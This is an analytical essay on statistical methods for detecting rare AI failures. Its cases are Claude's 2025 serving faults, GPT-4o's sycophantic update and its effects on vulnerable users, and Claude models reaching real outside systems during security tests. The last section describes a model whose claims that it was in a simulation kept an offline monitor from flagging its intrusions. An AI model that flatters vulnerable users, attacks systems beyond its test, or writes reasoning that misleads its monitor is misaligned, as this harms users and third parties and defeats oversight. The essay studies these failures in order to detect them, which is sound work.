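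But even a fair average can hide a concentrated failure. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus, while robotaxis cause 20 over the same distance, five of them beside a stopped school bus. The robotaxis cause a fifth as many injuries overall, but five times as many beside stopped school buses. Replacing the human drivers with robotaxis would prevent 80 injuries, and fixing the robotaxis' behaviour around school buses could prevent up to five more.

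Austin's cameras also film human drivers, so they could help test Waymo's claim about school buses. On January 12, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymos, but that doesn't show which kind of driver is safer, because far more human drivers are on the road. A fair test would also have to count how many Waymos and how many human drivers stopped.

The test would need to be repeated after major software updates. Human drivers don't all change their behaviour around school buses in the same month, but most of Waymo's fleet received the faulty release at about the same time. The cars' safety record from that summer was therefore poor evidence of how they would behave around a stopped school bus in October.

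## Claude's serving faults of 2025: errors that depended on which machine answered

Unlike Waymo's faulty release, which reached most of its cars, the three faults Anthropic introduced in August 2025 affected only some of the computers running its Claude models, so the quality of an answer depended on which machine produced it. Users complained for weeks before engineers found the causes. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes the problems entirely to these faults and says it never lowers quality to cope with heavy demand.

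Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own software adjustments, and Anthropic aims for equally good answers from all of them.

### Three faults in three weeks

On August 5, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Ordinary requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the system spread work across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% for Amazon's cloud customers and stayed under 0.0004% for Google's.

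The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on TPU servers. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random from the most likely ones. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault also affected the choice of the next token. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so many TPUs rank the candidate tokens together. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the likeliest token sometimes dropped out of the ranking. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

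In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This fault sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to return completely wrong ones, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together). It also depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

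| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server type | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, later on cloud services | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 4 (Opus 3: September 12) | Not published |

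### Why some users had trouble all day

While the routing fault was active, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had far more trouble than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones.

Suppose 100,000 people each send 50 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong servers. If the system chose a server separately for each request, a third of the users would have at least one bad request, but only about five people would have five or more. If it instead kept each person on one server for all 50 requests, the average would still be 0.8%, but 800 people would have every request go wrong and the other 99,200 would have none go wrong.

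The real routing was between these extremes, so some users were certain that Claude had become much worse and others were equally certain that nothing had changed. Both groups were describing their own experience correctly. A developer who saw only the complaints might reasonably have suspected that the unhappy users were causing the problem, for example by how they wrote their prompts.

### Why detection took weeks

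The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual fluctuation in feedback. Claude's answers vary even when everything works, because it picks tokens partly at random. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate, but the two newer faults were adding other symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routing change, because it had no clear way to match reports with recent changes.

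Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand, and tried the change on a small group. None of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could produce a wrong token and still answer a test question correctly.

Chance variation in test scores would also have hidden a small fault. Suppose Anthropic had sent a benchmark of 1,000 questions through the same system that served its users, and Claude normally answered 80% correctly. About eight questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 points. A benchmark on a separate test server would have missed the routing fault altogether.

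Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates, says that detailed user reports helped isolate the first two faults it announced, on September 9. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of these faults had also affected Opus 3.

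### Comparing one group of servers with another

Engineers could have found the routing fault by comparing failure rates between server pools (groups of machines with the same hardware and configuration), without reading any conversations. Banks use the same idea to trace card fraud to a shop.

Suppose an automated grader checks 100,000 ordinary requests a day and normally marks 2% of the answers as poor. On the wrong servers, the share is 6%:

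| Server pool | Answers checked | Poor answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right servers | 99,200 | 1,984 | 2.00% |
| Wrong servers | 800 | 48 | 6.00% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,032 | 2.03% |

The total number of poor answers is only 32 above the normal 2,000, or 0.7 standard deviations. On the wrong servers alone, the grader finds 48 poor answers instead of the expected 16, an excess of eight standard deviations. That would be a clear signal on the first day, even after correcting for comparing hundreds of pools.

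When the share of misrouted requests reaches 16%, the overall rate of poor answers in this example rises to 2.64%, which is 14 standard deviations above normal. A single overall average would then be enough to detect the fault, but by then it would affect 20 times as many requests as at the start.

Sticky routing complicates the calculation because requests from one conversation are not independent. If the 800 answers came from 40 conversations of 20 requests each, with a correlation of 0.1 between requests in the same conversation, the standard deviation would be 1.7 times as large. The excess would still be 4.7 standard deviations. Grading only one answer per conversation avoids this dependence.

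Detecting the other two faults would have required comparing different kinds of chip. For the corrupted output, a developer could also count a specific symptom, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English prompt that doesn't involve Thai. This is normally so rare that a handful of cases on TPUs and none elsewhere would deserve attention. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

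### Why a difference between pools is strong evidence of cause

In most of the earlier cases, the affected group differed from everyone else in other ways. Young men have more myocarditis even without a vaccine, and people who take insulin have more strokes because they have diabetes. But if a system assigns requests to servers without regard to who sent them or what they contain, each pool of servers gets nearly the same mix of easy and hard requests. Comparing the pools is much like running a randomised trial, and a large difference in quality almost certainly comes from something about the pool.

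The assignment is only nearly random. A pool for very long documents receives harder requests, so an analyst should compare ordinary requests in both pools. Servers in different regions handle different languages and are busy at different hours, and companies that buy Claude through a cloud service may use it for different tasks from people who buy it directly. An analyst can check the assignment by comparing the pools on something the server can't influence, such as the length of each conversation's first message. If the pools differ on that, the assignment was not random enough.

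A difference between pools also doesn't show whether the fault is in the chips, the compiler or a setting. Engineers can narrow this down by sending identical prompts to both pools, but an intermittent fault takes many attempts to reproduce. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The compiler fault might never have appeared in a test environment with little traffic, because it required particular batch sizes.

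### Adding up small excesses

A pool with a milder fault would not stand out in one day. Suppose the wrong servers had raised the share of poor answers only from 2% to 2.5%. The grader would find about 20 poor answers a day instead of 16 among its 800, an excess of one standard deviation.

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds up such excesses until they cross a limit. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2025), a guide to statistical software, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. Each day, the analyst updates a running total:

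new total = old total + today's count − expected count − allowance.

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up, and is usually half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. Here it is 2 poor answers, so each day adds the count minus 18. With the limit at five standard deviations, or 20 poor answers, ten days might look like this:

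| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answers | 19 | 22 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Running total | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 22 |

No day is two standard deviations above normal, but the total crosses the limit on the tenth day, which is about the average wait for a shift of this size. An alarm that went off only when a single day was three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days on average.

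The last day the total was zero also gives a rough start date for the problem. An analyst can compare that date with recent software changes, a connection Anthropic had trouble making in August.

With these settings, a CUSUM chart that tracks both rises and falls still gives a false alarm every 465 points on average, according to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook. With daily points, that is about 15 months for one pool but less than five days across 100 pools. Doubling the limit would lengthen the interval for 100 pools to more than a year, but detecting the one-standard-deviation shift would take about 20 days instead of ten.

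The betting test for vaccine reports limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a CUSUM chart limits only how often false alarms occur. But the chart is better at detecting a fault that begins late. Its total never falls below zero, so a year of good results doesn't delay the alarm when a new problem starts.

The chart also depends on an accurate expected count. In the earlier example, the overall excess of 0.7 standard deviations a day would trigger an alarm after about 18 days. But a rise in the normal rate from 2% to 2.03%, perhaps because users had started asking harder questions, would do the same. An analyst can avoid this false alarm by taking the expected count from the other pools on the same day, since harder questions would affect them too.

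### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers can't see which server answered them, but they can test whether a model's answers have changed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from a reference copy of the same model. Their test measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them.

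The test had a median power of 77.4% across various kinds of alteration, with an average of only 10 samples per prompt. The researchers then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the answers from 11 of them were distributed differently from those of Meta's released versions, though not necessarily worse.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this test rarely detects quantization in smaller models. Providers sometimes quantize a model, storing its numbers less precisely, to save money. The test's power to detect this was always below 20% and usually near 5%, about the rate at which a test with a 5% threshold raises false alarms. Differences in the software that runs a model could also make two genuine copies look different.

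Later methods get more information from each query. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigned to its tokens, not just the tokens, and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, supplied these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. This worked about as well as using probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

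Claude's routing fault would have been harder to detect, because most requests still got normal answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested for a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to another model. With 200 queries, the chance of detecting this ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and the set of prompts. At the routing fault's initial rate of 0.8%, an average of 1.6 out of 200 queries would have reached the wrong servers, with a 20% chance that none did. For a test that compares averages, the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests affected. Detecting a 0.8% rate would therefore take about 156 times as many queries as detecting a 10% rate, or over 31,000 instead of 200.

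Because of sticky routing, most or all of an outsider's 200 queries might go to the same server if they were sent in one conversation, so each query should start a new one. Anthropic could avoid the dilution because it knew which server had answered.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise test prompts and send those to the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which examines companies that resell access to AI models, therefore tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values, giving the smallest the most weight. A few prompts that the reseller fails to recognise can then be enough to expose it. For example, if one prompt out of 20 has a p-value of 0.0001 and the rest are at 0.5, the combined value is about 0.002.

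### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a similar problem that autumn, when users complained that its programming tool, Codex, had become worse. The company's usage figures showed nothing unusual. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its feedback form so that engineers could trace each complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. OpenAI also ran tests on every type of hardware and looked for features of requests that predicted whether users came back.

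The tests showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the data on returning users gave this some support. OpenAI stopped using those machines. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large fault that explained the complaints. Some of the decline came from longer sessions, in which the tool repeatedly summarised the conversation to save space and lost accuracy each time.

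Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the company's next major episode, in spring 2026, to three changes in the product. The servers worked normally, so comparing server pools would not have helped. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it told the model to write shorter answers, which made its programming worse.

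The effects overlapped and again looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the forgetting bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most sessions. To find that bug statistically, an analyst would have had to compare sessions by how long they had been idle. Anthropic eventually found a 3% drop in one evaluation after removing individual lines from the model's instructions.

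Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. If it randomly chooses the first users to receive a change, it can compare them with everyone else, much as it could have compared servers in 2025. To detect the forgetting bug this way, it would also have to look separately at sessions resumed after a long break, because the many other sessions would dilute the difference.

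## ChatGPT and vulnerable users: harm hidden in a small share of conversations

Trying a change on a few users first helps only if the developer measures the right outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a few users, and they liked it. OpenAI released the update to everyone on April 24 and 25, but began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. Besides praising users, the model encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

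### Good ratings for a harmful update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains how the update passed the company's checks. Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

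Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no test for it before release. OpenAI weighed the impressions of a few testers against good metrics and released the update.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn them in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

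Users soon posted examples online. Dai and colleagues recount that ChatGPT had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI monitored feedback and usage for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday. Dai and colleagues think the company noticed because so many people posted about the same problem. Sycophancy affected everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. A failure that affects only a few users and doesn't make a popular post could last much longer.

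### How an average rating hides a vulnerable minority

Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable to flattery in a way that can do serious harm. Before an update, all users rate 80% of answers positively. Afterwards, the figure rises to 82% for most users but falls to 40% for the vulnerable ones. The average is

0.999 × 82% + 0.001 × 40% = 81.96%,

so the update looks like an improvement of almost two percentage points. The collapse in the vulnerable group lowers the average by only 0.04 points.

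Ratings might not fall in the vulnerable group. According to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, people prefer and trust flattering answers, even though such answers make them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT confirms may give the answer a thumbs-up. Splitting the ratings by subgroup would then not reveal the harm, and the developer would need a different way to measure it.

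The developer would also struggle to define the subgroup. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that delusions develop when a user's existing vulnerability and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, the victims share a vulnerability that ordinary account data does not record.

The harm is also harder to see because it can develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. A grader who checks one answer at a time could miss this, and a short A/B test could end before it happens.

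### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The article also reports that researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study behind the idea was too small, and the suggestion lapsed for months.

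In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. The table converts them to people using the figure of 800 million weekly users in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
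|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these numbers substantially. Suppose 700 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the detection software finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The flagged share is then 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI's post does not give its software's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the 560,000 estimate.

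False alarms matter more when a flag leads to action. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone the company may notify if it detects a risk. The process uses trained reviewers as well as software, which should reduce mistaken alerts.

A weekly figure also doesn't determine the yearly total, which would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

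The estimates' main weakness is that they have no background rate. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur without chatbots, and OpenAI counted people who showed signs of them, not people whom ChatGPT had made worse. A randomised A/B test could separate the two. Suppose an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. With 100,000 users on each version, OpenAI would expect 84 such users on the new version and 70 on the old, a difference of only 1.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, it would need about 620,000 users on each version, and the two groups together would still be under 0.2% of all users. Errors in the detection software would raise the number needed.

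OpenAI also reported that a newer version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that broke the company's guidelines in these three areas. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI has since worked on risks that appear only when separate chats are read together. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. In tests across several chats, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of how many users are affected.

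### Looking for the change from outside

Researchers without access to OpenAI's logs can study what users post in public. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covering December 2022 to November 2025. They also designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, and asked when it would have detected a rise in emotional use.

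PuLSE learns its categories with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds recurring patterns without being told what to look for. A language model first turns each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild each list from a few patterns:

post ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

In the analysis of all three years, the autoencoder had 128 patterns, which the researchers call features, but could use only four for any one post. This limit forces each feature to capture something that many posts have in common. Another language model reads posts in which a feature is strong and gives the feature a label, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".

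The share of posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. For both, the best-fitting turning point was May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But the researchers considered only 12 release dates as possible turning points, and the closest dates before and after GPT-4o's release were in January and July 2024. The true change could therefore have begun weeks earlier or later, and OpenAI had also introduced a memory function in April 2024.

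For live monitoring, PuLSE uses 64 features and two kinds of sequential test, both based on the betting method from the vaccine study. The first checks whether the current features still describe new posts well. If they don't, PuLSE learns a new set, as it did in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The second checks whether a chosen feature has become more than 5% more common.

The date of the alert depended on which set of features the researchers used and how many they tested at once:

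| Features learned from posts up to | Closest feature to therapy | One tested | Three tested | 64 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An early therapy feature | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | December 19, 2024 | February 19, 2025 | May 30, 2025 |
| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | October 20, 2024 | October 29, 2024 | December 17, 2024 |

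With the April 2024 features, testing 64 features instead of one raised the alarm level from 2.3 to 6.5 but delayed the alert by only eight weeks. The choice of features mattered more. Those learned from the earliest posts never raised an alert, even without the correction for testing many features, probably because they described later therapy posts poorly. With the September 2023 features, the correction also delayed the alert substantially, and an analyst who tested all 64 would have received it only a month after the GPT-4o rollback.

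The October date was therefore partly luck, because PuLSE learned a better therapy feature shortly before GPT-4o came out. With the older feature set, the alert with three features would have come almost four months later.

### How much the alert would have told OpenAI

The alert on October 29 came six months before OpenAI wrote, after the rollback, that it had learned how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But the risk was already known. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, and newspapers were describing chatbots as therapists by late October. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, and PuLSE would have added a measurement of growth.

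Reddit users are a poor sample of ChatGPT users, since they tend to be younger and are more often male, white and educated. They also post about what seems new or upsetting, not about everything they do. These biases distort a trend less than a single percentage, provided the mix of people and their reasons for posting stay much the same. The 2,253 posts about therapy came from 2,052 different people, so a few enthusiasts did not produce the trend.

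A topic's share can also grow because other topics shrink. If a forum has 120 posts a day and 1.2 are about therapy, the share is 1%. If 20 posts about login problems disappear, the share becomes 1.2%, which is enough to eventually exceed PuLSE's 5% margin. But the forum would have had to lose about three quarters of its posts to lift the share from 0.7% to 3.0% this way, and it did not.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the researchers chose to test therapy after they knew it had become a public concern. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, but they doubt anyone would have thought it important. Posts about error messages, slow answers, lost conversations and privacy also became more common over the three years. Someone watching in 2024 would have had to decide which of these changes to investigate.

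An increase in posts about therapy does not necessarily mean more harm. About 20% of the therapy posts included a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. PuLSE detected a change in what people used ChatGPT for, or at least in what they wrote about, but it did not detect injuries and could not identify who was at risk.

### Evidence of injury

Medical records come closer to measuring injury. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose symptoms had apparently worsened through chatbot use.

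The researchers see their figure of 0.013% as consistent with OpenAI's estimates, but theirs is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of all ChatGPT users or messages in a week. The hospital's count also leaves out anyone who did not mention a chatbot, or whose doctor did not write it down. *The Parallel Consultation* adds that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it.

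Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, compared with about 16 expected if cases had been equally likely throughout the study. But chatbot use was growing, and news coverage in 2025 probably made doctors more likely to ask about it, much as publicity increased reports about vaccines and autism. The researchers say their study can't show that GPT-4o caused the increase.

The records offer a clue about who is vulnerable. Among the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. The odds ratio is

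(17 × 14) / (11 × 3) = 7.2,

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 31. The early stage of psychotic illness may therefore be especially risky, although doctors may also be readier to blame a chatbot when symptoms are new. A history of psychiatric medication did not distinguish the groups, since nearly everyone in both had one. If the danger is greatest around a first episode, some users may become vulnerable before any doctor has recorded a psychotic illness.

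*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest.

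These 19 people volunteered or came through a support group, so the study can't show how common such harm is. It also has no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, so it is unclear how unusual 80% is. Public collections of ordinary chats are a poor substitute. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that they don't capture how vulnerable people use chatbots over long periods.

Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Researchers could then compare patients who got worse with similar patients who used chatbots safely, as the carbamazepine researchers did with people who had tolerated the drug. Because the hospital would supply the diagnoses and patients their conversations, the study would not depend on an AI company guessing from messages who is ill.

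## Claude's test transcripts: searching 481 million records for a few incidents

A company that tests its own model has a full transcript of each run, including the model's instructions, written reasoning, actions and their results. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts from tests and training for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during a security test, and found four.

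On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own security tests on July 23, and it suspended them the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

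In these tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests more closely, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of transcripts would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of six affected runs.

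The July search was also incomplete, because the AI agents it relied on to look through the records missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this discovery and the search of 481 million transcripts that followed, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

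### What the four incidents had in common

All four incidents, which involved seven runs, happened in tests built by the same supplier, Irregular, and in each a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. In three of the four, Claude turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target or to get what it needed from that target. The combination of internet access and being stuck on a task may therefore have triggered the incidents.

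This makes it hard to say how rare the failure is. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, while the six runs in the July search were one in 23,500. Neither figure measures the risk that Claude will attack an outside system when it has the opportunity. To estimate that risk, Anthropic would need to count the runs in which the connection was open and Claude was stuck, including those in which it gave up or kept to the exercise.

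### Why nearly every alarm is false

The wider search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review in the second. The first stage has to use little compute per transcript because it processes all of them. Claude's review takes more compute, so it is limited to the escalated transcripts.

Even among the escalated transcripts, only one in 1.3 million came from an affected run. Suppose the second stage detects 99% of affected runs and wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. It would produce

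true alarms = 7 × 0.99 ≈ 7,

false alarms = 9,200,000 × 0.001 = 9,200.

Only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real, even though the classifier classifies about 99.9% of the transcripts correctly. At 20 minutes per alarm, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to check them all. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one harmless transcript in 1.3 million.

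Without the first stage, the same error rate would produce 481,000 false alarms. But the first stage probably prevents fewer false alarms than this comparison suggests, because it passes on the harmless transcripts that the second stage is most likely to wrongly flag, those in which Claude seems to be using the internet. The first stage is useful mainly because it saves money, but it adds another chance to miss an incident. If the first stage keeps 90% of incidents and the second detects 99% of those, the whole search detects 89%.

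Searching only the transcripts that share a feature with the known incidents can reduce false alarms much more. Suppose 20,000 of the transcripts came from the supplier's tests. The same classifier would raise about 20 false alarms among them and 7 true ones, so about one alarm in four would be real. Banks narrow their search in the same way when they trace card fraud to one shop. But a developer can do this only after it has found the first few incidents, and it still needs a wide search for incidents that happened elsewhere.

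### How many incidents the search could have missed

The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four are too few to show that it rarely misses one. If the search detects a share *s* of such incidents, the chance that it finds all four is *s*⁴. This falls to 5% when *s* is 0.47, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the search detects at least 47% of incidents like these.

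Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of them were attacks on the same organisation in the same test, so a search that detects one will probably detect the others. Even 47% may be too high, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search.

The search found no new incidents, so there are unlikely to be many undiscovered ones of the same kind. If the search detected only 47% of incidents and there were five more to find, the chance of missing all five would be about 4%. But the detection rate could be close to zero for a different kind of incident. For example, the first stage would have discarded any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

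Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would hardly help with incidents this rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found no incidents, the usual 95% upper bound on the incident rate would be 3 in 10,000, which would be consistent with up to about 140,000 incidents among the 472 million.

A developer can learn more by planting artificial incidents, as the BreachRadar researchers did with card breaches. If the developer plants 59 incidents and the search finds them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of incidents like those. The planted incidents should vary, and some should include a plausible excuse from the model.

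A developer can search only the records it has. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's September assessment does not include that incident.

### A blind spot shared by the model and its monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One is an offline monitor, in which another Claude model reads transcripts afterward. Another is the classifier behind auto mode, a Claude Code feature that checks actions before Claude carries them out. Anthropic does not use this classifier in security tests because it would flag too much.

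| Model in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Enough to flag the incident | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model's actions affected 15 outside systems and gave it access to a security company's database. Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as a reason to judge its actions permissible. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

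So the same false statement accompanied the harmful actions and hid them from the monitor. It also influenced the investigators. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

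One reason for the change was an experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and they classified 79% as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did after it had committed to a plan.

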